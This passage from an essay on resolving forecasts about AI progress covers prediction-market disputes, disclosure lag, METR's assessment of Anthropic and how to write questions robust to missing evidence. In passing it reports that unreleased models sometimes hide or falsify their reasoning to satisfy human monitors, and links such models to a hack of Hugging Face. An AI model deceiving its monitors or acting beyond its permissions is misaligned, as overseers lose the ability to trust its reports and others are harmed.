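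The plain wording favours YES. Requiring confirmation by the deadline is a sensible way to close a market on time, but the rule should have been in the text from the start. It was also hardly needed here, since the proof arrived within a day and before the final ruling. Metaculus dates an event by when it happened, even if the proof comes later, so the same question would probably have resolved YES there.

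One trader, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued that UMA's voters had to follow Polymarket's note even if they thought the outcome ridiculous. If that is right, Polymarket effectively decided the resolution when it issued the note.

Polymarket's markets on whether Strategy would sell bitcoin by June 30 and by December 31 resolved YES without a dispute (The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026)). Those resolutions don't support either side's case, because both the sale and the filing came before those deadlines. Two traders sued Polymarket in a New York court on July 3, alleging breach of contract and deceptive practices (The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026)). In their complaint, they describe the company's filing as the market's designated resolution source (The Defiant's *Traders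 Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026)).

Evidence published before the deadline can also turn out to be wrong. According to *Mantic Monday*, Kalshi once resolved a market on the Oscars' television audience using the first figure in the *New York Times*. The newspaper published a higher figure the next day, but Kalshi kept its ruling because the criteria required only that a major news source publish a number.

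### When a Mythos model had another name

Polymarket's AI markets have had similar trouble with names. The rules of Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* required Anthropic to make the model available to the general public; private access did not count. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic gave the public a model of the same class under the name Claude Fable 5. A strict reader could have objected that the public still had no model called Mythos. Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?*, an archived copy of the market for that date, records a YES resolution. There is no sign that the market went to a token vote.

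For the next release, Polymarket wrote a new market to avoid arguments over the model's name. The market's rules, reproduced in Orrery (2026), cover any model with "Mythos" in its name and any that Anthropic officially describes as "Mythos-class" or similar.

Kalshi ran separate markets on the next Mythos-class model and on a public release of a model called Mythos. According to Stokastic's *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (2026), the release of Claude Fable 5.1 settled the first market as YES. Claude Mythos 5.1 had the name the second market required, but Anthropic offered it only to approved organisations, so that market stayed open.

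### What each remedy costs traders

Any ruling on unclear text takes money from someone who read it differently, and the effects can be uneven. In the Strategy market, a trader called 0xDinosaur had bought 49,696 YES shares for about $35,000, or roughly 70 cents each. Another, Surprised-Legacy, had bet $19,610 on YES at around 11 cents a share and stood to receive about $200,000.

| Ruling | 0xDinosaur | Surprised-Legacy |
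|---|---|---|
| YES | gains $14,700 | gains $180,400 |
| NO | loses $35,000 | loses $19,600 |
| 50-50 | loses $10,200 | gains $80,400 |
| Return of all stakes | breaks even | breaks even |

A 50-50 ruling would have cost one bettor almost a third of their stake and paid the other about five times theirs, even though it looks like a compromise. Returning stakes protects people who misread the rules, but it denies winnings to those who were right. When Manifold returns stakes, it also takes back profits from traders who sold early and may no longer care how the market resolves.

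People who relied on the old text can lose their whole stake when it is clarified. Polymarket cannot easily apply a clarification only to later buyers, because a YES share bought on May 30 is identical to one bought on June 2. The fairest time to clarify is therefore before any decisive evidence appears, when traders on either side can still sell at a reasonable price. Vluzko's early comment on the ability of entry-level coders met that condition, while Polymarket's note on Strategy came on the day of the filing.

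Galaxy Research, which criticised the Strategy ruling, wants platforms to lock the criteria when a market opens. Traders could then rely on the text, but any mistakes in it would be permanent. If Manifold had locked its coder market after the faulty summary, a strict resolver would have had to declare NO regardless of what AI could do. Locking the criteria also doesn't help when a company abolishes the threshold a question depends on.

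Opening a new market, as Polymarket did for Mythos-class models, lets holders of the old one keep their positions. But it splits trading between the two markets, and someone still has to resolve the old one.

Waiting for better evidence delays everyone's payout. At 5% annual interest, a six-month wait would have cost 0xDinosaur about $875 on the $35,000 stake, much less than the wrong ruling. In the Strategy market, a one-day wait was enough to get better evidence.

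## When the decisive evidence is hidden inside laboratories

Waiting a day settled the facts in the Strategy market because the company reported its bitcoin sale in a regulatory filing. An AI company has no comparable filing to make when its models start doing its researchers' jobs, so a resolver could wait months or years for proof.

### The model, its use and its effect

Outsiders may not know what model a company has, how its staff use it, or how much it speeds up the company's research. A question on whether AI *can* do a researcher's job depends mostly on the model, one on whether a company has handed over the job depends on how its staff use the model, and one on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress depends on the speedup. A leak about one of these may reveal nothing about the others.

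The gap between private and public models appears to be large. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some staff want future frontier models to be used only inside the company that built them. If that happened, a question that relied on public releases or leaderboards would be resolved using models that the companies had already surpassed.

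The public has seen some of what the unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also attributes some serious safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. These events show that the models are powerful, but not that they can run a research programme.

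How AI companies use their own models is harder to observe. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks these companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. If he is roughly right, a model that anyone can buy might do things inside the company that no customer could afford to try. An outsider who tested the public version would then underestimate how much the model contributes to research.

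The company may not have complete information either. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. If so, an agent's own record of an experiment would be poor evidence of what it did, even for a resolver with access to the company's logs.

### How a disclosure lag lowers the chance of a YES

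Disclosure lag is the time between a company reaching a milestone and public evidence of it appearing. Suppose a question opens at month 0 and counts only the evidence available at its deadline, month T. Let f(t) be the probability density of the milestone happening at month t, and let D(s) be the probability that evidence appears within s months of the event. Leaving aside any false YES,

P(YES by T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) × D(T − t) dt

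A milestone at month t leaves T − t months for the evidence to come out. The integral adds up, over every t, the chance that the milestone happens then and becomes public by month T.

For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 60% chance of happening within 24 months, spread evenly at 2.5 percentage points a month. If evidence always takes six months to appear, only a milestone in the first 18 months can produce a YES by the deadline. The chance of a YES is therefore 18 × 2.5, or 45%, and the other 15 points are false NOs. If the resolver waits until month 30 to decide whether the milestone happened by month 24, the chance of a YES returns to 60%.

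With the same numbers, if nothing has become public by month 24, the chance that the milestone has already happened is 0.15 ÷ 0.55, or about 27%. A resolver who treated the company's silence as NO would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Waiting six months works so well here because the lag is fixed and every milestone eventually becomes public. Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption about the event and the lag | YES at month 24 | YES if checked at month 30 | YES if checked at month 36 |
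|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of exactly six months | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| Lag varies, with an average of six months | 45% | 55% | 58% |
| Lag of exactly six months, but one milestone in five never becomes public | 36% | 48% | 48% |
| Lag of exactly six months, with the event more likely later in the period | 34% | 60% | 60% |

The second row uses an exponential distribution, D(s) = 1 − e^(−s/6), in which many lags are short and a few are very long. Because of the long lags, even a year's wait does not recover the full 60%. In the third row, some milestones stay secret however long the wait. The last row makes the density rise in proportion to t, as a forecaster might if she expected progress to build up over the two years. This puts more of the probability in the final six months, when it is too late for evidence to appear.

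Part of the lag can come before the company has anything to disclose, because it takes several new models to distinguish a faster pace of research from one unusually good model. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic dates from about October 2025, but METR did not publish its estimate until November 2026. Smaller estimates came out in the meantime. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A question with a low threshold could therefore have resolved earlier than one that required a doubling.

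### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of what access to a lab's internal evidence adds. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, as well as the company's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

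METR's access had limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa reports. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include. Under other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these fitted the data about equally well.

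When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR's overall judgment, which also drew on evidence it could not publish, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and some members of the team disagreed with the conclusion. The outcome of a question on Anthropic's pace would depend on which figure its author had chosen:

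| Figure in the criteria | Value | At least 1.5 times the earlier pace? | At least twice the earlier pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in Anthropic's scores | 1.9 | YES | NO |
| Lower end of the interval | 1.5 | YES, barely | NO |
| Trend with other developers' models added | 1.4 | NO | NO |
| METR's overall judgment | "around twice" | YES | Open to dispute |

A question about AI's contribution would also require an estimate of how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October 2026. If that share applies to the benchmark trend, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one. A question on whether Anthropic's pace had doubled *because of AI* would then resolve NO, even if the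 resolver rounded 1.9 up to 2. METR described the 80% as very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had not agreed on a figure.

In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to code, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A resolver who saw only that figure, perhaps in a leaked screenshot, would have got a very misleading impression of the pace of progress.

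Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Data on unreleased models made that account hard to defend. Even well-informed people had expected less acceleration. METR's team had not anticipated a substantial amount, and Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher whose formula Kwa used, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

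METR's access also produced evidence for resolving a question NO, which outsiders can rarely get. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might do so soon. For a question on whether AI had replaced Anthropic's researchers by October 2026, the finding is much better grounds for NO than the company's silence would have been. It does not cover OpenAI or Google, so a question about "any AI company" would need similar evidence from each of them.

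### Resolving on evidence that nobody can publish

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of acceleration, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR reported that it had found nothing likely to stop the acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot examine the analysis behind that finding.

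According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning and thought readers had to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

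People routinely accept a financial auditor's opinion without seeing the company's ledgers, but auditors work to published standards and can be sued for a careless opinion. There is no agreed standard method for measuring the pace of AI research. METR's independence rested instead on its control over its own methods and conclusions, and on its right to disclose whether important findings depended on redacted evidence.

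METR also volunteered reasons for doubt. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

The value of such a verdict depends on how often METR would reach it if it were false. Suppose a resolver initially sees a 50% chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled. If METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't, its report should raise the resolver's probability to 80%. But if the company could steer METR towards favourable data, so that METR would report a doubling 40% of the time when none had happened, the report should raise the probability only to 67%. The resolver can't see the data METR didn't get, so it is hard to tell which case applies.

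It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have favoured. A company selling shares might want investors to think its research was speeding up, but its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not end the argument, because a panel of outside judges who saw all of it could still disagree. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

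A resolver can reasonably use METR's verdict if the criteria name METR's published conclusion as the resolution source. Forecasters then know that they are predicting what METR will report, and can allow for the chance that METR is wrong. Using the verdict to settle a question that never mentioned METR is harder to justify, because people who had bet on the other outcome could not challenge the hidden evidence. On Polymarket, the result of such a dispute would depend on how far token holders trusted METR.

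A question that names METR also depends on the assessment taking place. Anthropic invited METR and could decide not to do so again, so a question closing at the end of 2027 might have no report to resolve on. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That makes further reports more likely, though Anthropic kept the power to require redactions. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. For a forecasting question, repeatability may matter most, since two reports that used different methods could appear to show a change in pace that never happened.

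METR's earlier work with Anthropic was a weaker basis for resolving a question. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw some of this evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### Betting with inside knowledge

Some people have the evidence before the public does, including the company's researchers and executives, outside evaluators, and anyone they confide in. They can profit from a prediction market by betting before the evidence comes out.

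Their bets can make a price a worse guide to what AI can do, even when they make it a better forecast of the resolution. In the example of the two-year question with a fixed six-month lag, suppose nothing has come out by month 20. Outsiders can infer that the milestone did not happen in the first 14 months. A YES now requires it to have happened between months 14 and 18, which has a 15% chance (0.10 ÷ 0.65).

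An employee knows that the company reached the milestone last month, in month 19. The evidence will come out in month 25, after the deadline, so the employee bets on NO. The price of YES falls from 15 cents towards zero. Outsiders who notice the fall will probably take it as bad news about AI, even though the company has already reached the milestone.

This bet returns only 18%, because a NO share costs 85 cents and pays a dollar. A colleague who knew that the company had reached the milestone in month 16, and would announce it in month 22, could buy YES at 15 cents and get back almost seven times the stake. Insiders therefore have much more to gain from betting on a surprise announcement than on continued silence. The Information reported real odds in this range, with Kalshi and Polymarket putting the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year at 11% to 15%.

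Some insiders can also influence the outcome. An executive with a bet on YES could have a blog post published a week early, and whoever drafts the post could add the word "autonomous". A few thousand dollars might sway an employee who is choosing between two acceptable wordings on the last day of the month, though it is unlikely to sway a company worth more than a trillion.

Kalshi's rules forbid trading on material information that isn't public, and US commodities law can treat a bet that uses an employer's secrets as fraud. AI companies can also discipline staff for breaking confidentiality agreements. Enforcement is harder on Polymarket, where someone can trade from a cryptocurrency wallet that doesn't carry their name. Manifold uses play money, so there is less reason to cheat. No exchange monitors private bets, so it makes sense to ask before staking money whether the other person works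 for one of the companies involved or has an agreement with it.

One argument for letting insiders trade is that their bets could alert the public to something a company was concealing. But those bets would be hard to interpret, as the example shows. The insiders' profits would also come from other traders, some of whom would stop trading if they expected to lose to people who knew the answer.

### What disclosure laws would give a resolver

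Under existing rules, most information about internal models goes to regulators, and resolvers cannot read it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. State law exempts those summaries from public-records requests. The summaries also cover a different subject from most forecasting questions, because a company could automate a great deal of research and still judge the catastrophic risk to be low.

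The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar gap. Companies that sign it report on the risks of their most capable models to the EU's AI Office before putting them on the market, but they may publish only a summary or, in some cases, nothing. A company might not have to report on a model it never puts on the market.

OpenAI's call for public tracking of how far AI is improving itself comes closer to what a resolver needs, but a duty to track this would require a definition of self-improvement. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) connects the question of what counts as AI-driven self-improvement to proposals to regulate the laboratories.

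The date a model becomes available to most of a company's employees would be useful to disclose and would need almost no interpretation. METR's assessment used this date for Anthropic's models, which places those never released on the same timeline as public ones. If a law required companies to publish the date within three months, outsiders would at least know when a new model was in use. If they could recognise a milestone from such a notice, halving the six-month lag in the earlier example would raise the chance of a YES by the deadline from 45% to 52.5%.

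The notice would not reveal what the model did for research. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want laboratories to monitor the automation of their own research in standardised formats. They expect individual companies to hesitate, since the figures could help competitors or attract regulators, and suggest that industry commitments or government agreements might overcome this reluctance. But resolvers still would not see the figures if an agreement shared them only with other laboratories and the government.

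Congress could also subpoena Anthropic for the evidence it redacted, a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz supports. A subpoena might produce METR's full findings, but a committee could keep commercial secrets confidential. It would be reckless to write a forecasting question that depended on a subpoena.

### Whether the truth comes out soon enough

Secrecy arguably matters little for very large changes. A company whose AI had taken over its research would probably release better products, spend its money differently and lose some staff who disapproved. More than two dozen people were willing to discuss Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models with one reporter. Companies also volunteer information. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used previously unreported internal data to show that AI was already speeding up the company's work. The most important statement about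 Anthropic's pace of research came in a filing for investors.

Outsiders can sometimes work out the answer before the company announces it. Cotra, whose colleagues at METR wrote the assessment, compared it with Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz quoted her on November 9, the day before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. But the assessment had required eleven weeks of access, so this case supports giving evaluators access more than it supports relying on leaks.

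Products and revenue are much less specific evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company's own growth accelerates.

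Suppose OpenAI's revenue grows 3.5-fold every year, Anthropic's grows tenfold, and Anthropic starts with 20% of the combined total. Combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, which raises Anthropic's share to 42%. Because of that larger share, combined revenue grows 6.2-fold in the second year, even though neither company is growing faster than before. A resolver who treated rising growth in combined revenue as a sign of automated research could be wrong about whether either company's sales growth had sped up, as well as about what was happening in their laboratories.

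Leaks have a similar weakness. Mills's sources described models that were much more powerful and difficult to control, but didn't say what share of research work the models did or report a measured speed-up. Sarma and colleagues think that outsiders who infer the degree of automation from indirect signals will get far less reliable results than the laboratories could by measuring it themselves. The evidence at Anthropic supports this view, because public benchmark scores, staff polls and the company's August risk report would each have led to a different answer from METR's.

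The harm from late disclosure depends largely on the question's deadline. If the milestone has a 60% chance of occurring, spread evenly over ten years, a six-month lag lowers the chance of a YES only to 57%, compared with 45% for the two-year question. But a long deadline offers less protection when AI is improving quickly. At twice the earlier pace, six months of secrecy hides as much progress as a year used to, so the public could be further behind even if companies disclosed their results as promptly as before.

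Secrecy makes a question hardest to resolve when the threshold is precise and the true value is close to it. If a laboratory stopped needing human researchers, leaks would probably reveal it within a year or so. But leaks are unlikely ever to establish whether Anthropic's pace had doubled by October 2026. Even METR, after eleven weeks inside the company, could not rule out a factor of 1.3 or 3.

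## Designing questions and bets that can survive missing evidence

A question writer can decide in advance what happens if a laboratory publishes its evidence late or not at all. A good question to practise on is "Will an AI replace a machine learning researcher by the end of 2028?"

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the clairvoyance test, which comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say for certain how it should resolve. The question about the researcher fails because even a clairvoyant would have to ask which researcher, at what cost and with how much human help.

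Passing the clairvoyance test would not be enough, because a resolver, unlike a clairvoyant, can't see inside a laboratory. The criteria also have to cover what the resolver should do when the answer exists but outsiders don't have it.

### Rewriting the question

The rewritten question is about whether an AI is able to do the job, not whether a company has dismissed anyone.

The question should cover all six categories in Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Assignments of one to four weeks are long enough for a system to choose an approach, get stuck and recover. They should be drawn at random from work that the company is about to give its staff, so that the company can't pick only easy ones. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide from Parallel Forecast, lists such "trivial pathways" among the common faults of technical questions. Using upcoming work also makes it unlikely that the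 AI has already seen the answers.

To set the human standard, a researcher with one to three years' experience at the company does each assignment separately from the AI. Reviewers then compare the two results without knowing which one is the AI's. The AI passes if they rate its result at least as good in at least half the cases. Using more assignments makes a lucky pass less likely. An AI whose work is good enough only 40% of the time would pass about 24% of the time with 20 assignments, but about 10% of the time with 50.

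The cost limit is what it would cost to employ the person for the same work. If a researcher costs $600,000 a year, a two-week assignment allows about $23,000 of computing. Failed attempts have to count towards the limit, or the company could run the AI a hundred times and submit the best result.

The easiest way to limit human help is to give the AI and the researcher the same written brief and forbid anyone to correct the AI's work before it is finished. This avoids having to count instructions, which the judges of the bet on autonomous research will have to do.

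A question that borrows a definition should state its version and date. Epoch AI may revise its list, as Anthropic rewrote its thresholds, so the question should include a copy of the list. What official statistics measure can also change. The bettors in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* agreed that output per person means output per human, in case a government ever counts AI systems in the population. In a similar bet with the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, the economist Bryan Caplan promised to count production that official figures leave out, such as things that AIs build in outer space (Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*).

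The question also needs two dates. The AI must reach the standard before January 1, 2029, but the evidence can appear until the end of 2029, which allows for a disclosure lag of at least a year. The growth bet has a similar gap. The last quarter that counts is the fourth quarter of 2033, and the bettors wait for its first official estimate, which they expect in early 2034. If the result is close to the threshold, they use the government's third estimate instead. Revisions after settlement don't reopen the bet.

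A question with only one resolution source can resolve incorrectly even when the answer is widely known. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The department never confirmed the launch, so the question resolved NO.

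Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* therefore tells writers to decide whether they want to forecast what a source will publish or what is true, and to list fallback sources if they want the truth. The checklist also warns against questions that depend on somebody using particular words, because a public figure under pressure will often choose vague ones. For the researcher question, the best source is an outside evaluator who has seen the results, followed by a company report that includes them, but an announcement without figures shouldn't count.

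If the available sources can't settle a question or bet, someone has to judge it. In 2016, two people bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for less than $100. As the bet neared its end in 2021, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, so an arbiter had to define them (*Types of specification problems in forecasting*). Naming the judges and their replacements at the start avoids a dispute over who they should be.

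### What to do when a company stays silent

Suppose there is a 40% chance that an AI meets the standard in time, and that half of all successes become public by the checking date. Suppose also that nobody can prove a failure and nobody fakes a success. The fair price of a YES share then depends on what happens when no proof appears:

| Rule if no proof appears | Fair price of YES |
|---|---|
| Resolve NO | 0.20 |
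| Return all stakes | close to 1.00 |
| Resolve to the judges' probability | 0.40 |

Under the first rule, YES shares pay out only if a success becomes public. If stakes are returned instead, YES traders lose only when somebody can prove a failure, so they will pay almost a dollar for a share. Metaculus annuls questions with this fault.

The third rule gives the right price if the judges are well calibrated. When no proof has appeared, the chance that an AI met the standard anyway is 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 25%. The share is worth 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40, the same as the chance of the event. The choice of judges still matters, because a panel that always answered 5% would lower the price to 0.24, but even that would distort the price less than an automatic NO.

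The finished text uses the third rule:

> **Will an AI match machine learning researchers at their own work before 2029?** The milestone is that, before January 1, 2029 (UTC), OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had a single AI system that passed the comparison below, or would have passed it if the company had run it. (1) The company randomly draws at least 50 assignments from research it is about to give its staff. Each should take a person one to four weeks, and together they cover all six categories in the attached copy of Epoch AI's 2026 task list. (2) The system and a researcher with one to three years' experience at the company do each assignment separately. Reviewers who do not know which is which rate the system's result at least as good in at least half of the assignments. (3) The system's computing, including failed attempts, costs no more in total at public chip rental prices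 than employing the researchers for the same assignments. (4) Both get the same written brief, and nobody corrects the system's work before it submits a result. Evidence must be public by December 31, 2029, and come from one of these sources, in order of priority: (a) a report by an outside evaluator who saw the results, (b) a company report that gives the results for all four conditions, or (c) sworn testimony or an official filing that gives them. An evaluator may withhold data but must publish a finding on each condition. If sources conflict, the higher one prevails. The question resolves YES as soon as one of these sources shows that a system passed. It resolves NO if outside evaluators with access to all three companies find that no system could have passed before the deadline. Otherwise, after December 31, 2029, Judges A, B and C each estimate the probability of the milestone, and the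 question resolves to the median. They must not treat silence alone as proof of NO. Judges D and E are reserves, and no judge may bet on the question. Later evidence does not reopen it.

The words "would have passed" make the question harder to judge, but they keep it from resolving NO merely because no company ran the comparison.

A Manifold creator could use this text with few changes. Metaculus can't resolve yes-or-no questions to a percentage, so its administrators would have to resolve the question as Ambiguous where the judges would have given a probability.

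### Three invented outcomes

In a clear success, a company lets an outside evaluator supervise the comparison in May 2028. The AI's result is at least as good as the researchers' in 31 of the 50 assignments, at 40% of the cost. The evaluator publishes the results in August, and the question resolves YES that month. The original one-line question would probably have resolved YES too, although somebody would have objected that no researcher had lost their job.

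Suppose that in November 2028 a company announces "the first AI to replace a researcher" and publishes no data. A resolver with only the one-line question might accept this. Under the finished text, the announcement isn't a valid source, so the question stays open for another year. No further evidence appears, and the judges put the probability at 10%, 20% and 45%. The question resolves to 20%, and someone who bought YES at 50 cents on the day of the announcement loses 30 cents a share.

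In the last case, a system passes in October 2028 and the company keeps it secret. The results come out in an investor filing in August 2029. The one-line question would already have resolved NO in January, whereas the finished one resolves YES. But if the filing came in February 2030, the judges might already have settled on 15%, and the outcome would stay there despite the proof. A later checking date would catch more of these cases but make everyone wait longer for their money.

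### Ladders of easier and harder questions

Even a well-written question gives only one number. A forecast of 35% could mean that AI will probably just miss the standard or that it will probably get nowhere near it. A ladder, which is a set of similar questions with rising thresholds, can distinguish these. For example, forecasters might give these chances that the AI's work is at least as good as the researcher's:

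| Share of assignments | Forecast |
|---|---|
| At least 25% | 60% |
| At least 50% | 35% |
| At least 75% | 15% |

The first two rows imply a 25% chance that the AI will match researchers on at least a quarter of assignments but fewer than half. A ladder can also use partial evidence. If an evaluator confirmed the 25% level but the company redacted the exact figure, the chance that the AI had also reached the 50% level would rise from 35% to 0.35 ÷ 0.60, or about 58%, assuming the redaction was not evidence of a higher or lower figure.

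A series of increasingly hard questions works only if passing a harder question guarantees passing the easier ones. A model could have reached Anthropic's old level 5 before level 4, even though the levels appeared to be successive steps. Forecasters also have to keep their answers consistent across the questions. Metaculus can show related questions together on one page, which helps, but it does not force the combined forecasts to be consistent with each other.

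A ladder splits traders' attention across several questions that all depend on the same evidence. If the company publishes nothing, the judges have to estimate whether each threshold was met.

### Bundles of proxies

Metaculus suggests splitting a vague question into several checkable ones. For "Will the US decline as a world power?", its examples are whether the US will lose first place in the IMF's GDP rankings, whether the dollar will stop being the main reserve currency, and whether public debt will exceed 200% of GDP. A similar set for AI research might include questions about a test score, a headcount and an outside evaluator's report.

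The writer has to state how to combine the proxies in a bundle into a single answer. Suppose a question resolves YES if at least three of five proxies are positive, and each proxy is positive 80% of the time if AI can do the job and 20% of the time if it can't. If the proxies' errors are independent, this rule gives the right answer 94% of the time.

The rule also has to cover proxies that disappear, as OpenAI's private test did in July 2026. If two of the five disappear and the question still requires three positive results, all three remaining proxies have to be positive, and the chance of a correct YES falls from 94% to 51%. Requiring a majority of the remaining proxies lowers that chance only to 90%, though it makes a false YES slightly more likely than with all five.

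The calculation no longer holds when the proxies all come from one company. Suppose a resolver starts with a 50% chance that AI can do the job. One positive proxy raises this to 80%, and three independent ones raise it to 98%. But suppose that, when AI can't do the job, there is a 10% chance that the company exaggerates enough to make all three proxies positive. Even if each proxy still has the same overall error rate, three positives now raise the probability only to 83%, which is 3 percentage points higher than with one.

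Anthropic's figures on staff productivity, merged code and the share of research that Claude leads measure different things, but Anthropic chose what to measure and publish for all three. A test by an outside evaluator would add more evidence than another figure from Anthropic. A newspaper article would add no more than another company figure if the reporter relied only on Anthropic's word.

### Resolving to a percentage

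According to Manifold Markets, when a market on Manifold resolves to a percentage, each YES share pays that percentage of one unit of play money and each NO share pays the rest. At 30%, 100 YES shares pay 30 units and 100 NO shares pay 70.

*How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a post on Manifold, argues that when something only partly happened, a partial payout is often fairer than cancelling the market. The creator can decide that the event "counts as 75% YES" and pay out on that basis. The post makes an exception for markets whose criteria specify cancellation.

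A resolution of 75% could mean that an AI did three-quarters of a researcher's job, or that the judges are 75% sure it did all of it. Someone who was certain that AI would do exactly three-quarters of the job should pay 75 cents for a share under the first meaning and almost nothing under the second. The criteria should specify which meaning applies. The finished text uses the judges' probability because its purpose is to deal with missing evidence, and the ladder measures partial success better.

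### Scoring forecasts when no verdict will come

A scoring rule normally rewards honesty by comparing forecasts with what happened. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with YES counted as 1 and NO as 0, so lower scores are better. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that such rules still work if the truth is revealed only occasionally, because even a small chance of being scored makes honesty the forecaster's best strategy.

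That holds only if the chance of finding out is the same whatever the answer is. News of a success inside an AI company is more likely to come out than news of a failure. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AI has replaced researchers, and that outsiders will learn the truth half the time if it has and 10% of the time if it hasn't. If she gets a score only when the truth comes out, her best forecast is (0.40 × 0.50) ÷ (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.10), or 77%.

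Some methods work without an outcome because they score forecasters against each other. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that divides skilled forecasters into two separate groups and rewards each person for being close to the other group's median. If that median is 30%, the squared error is 0.0025 for a forecast of 35% and 0.09 for a forecast of 60%.

Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters do best by reporting their honest estimates if they expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth. Otherwise, they may settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all answer zero without doing any work, or all answer 500 million after careful modelling, and in either case nobody could gain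 by changing only their own answer. If two of them know that the third always does the careful work, their best strategy is to do it too.

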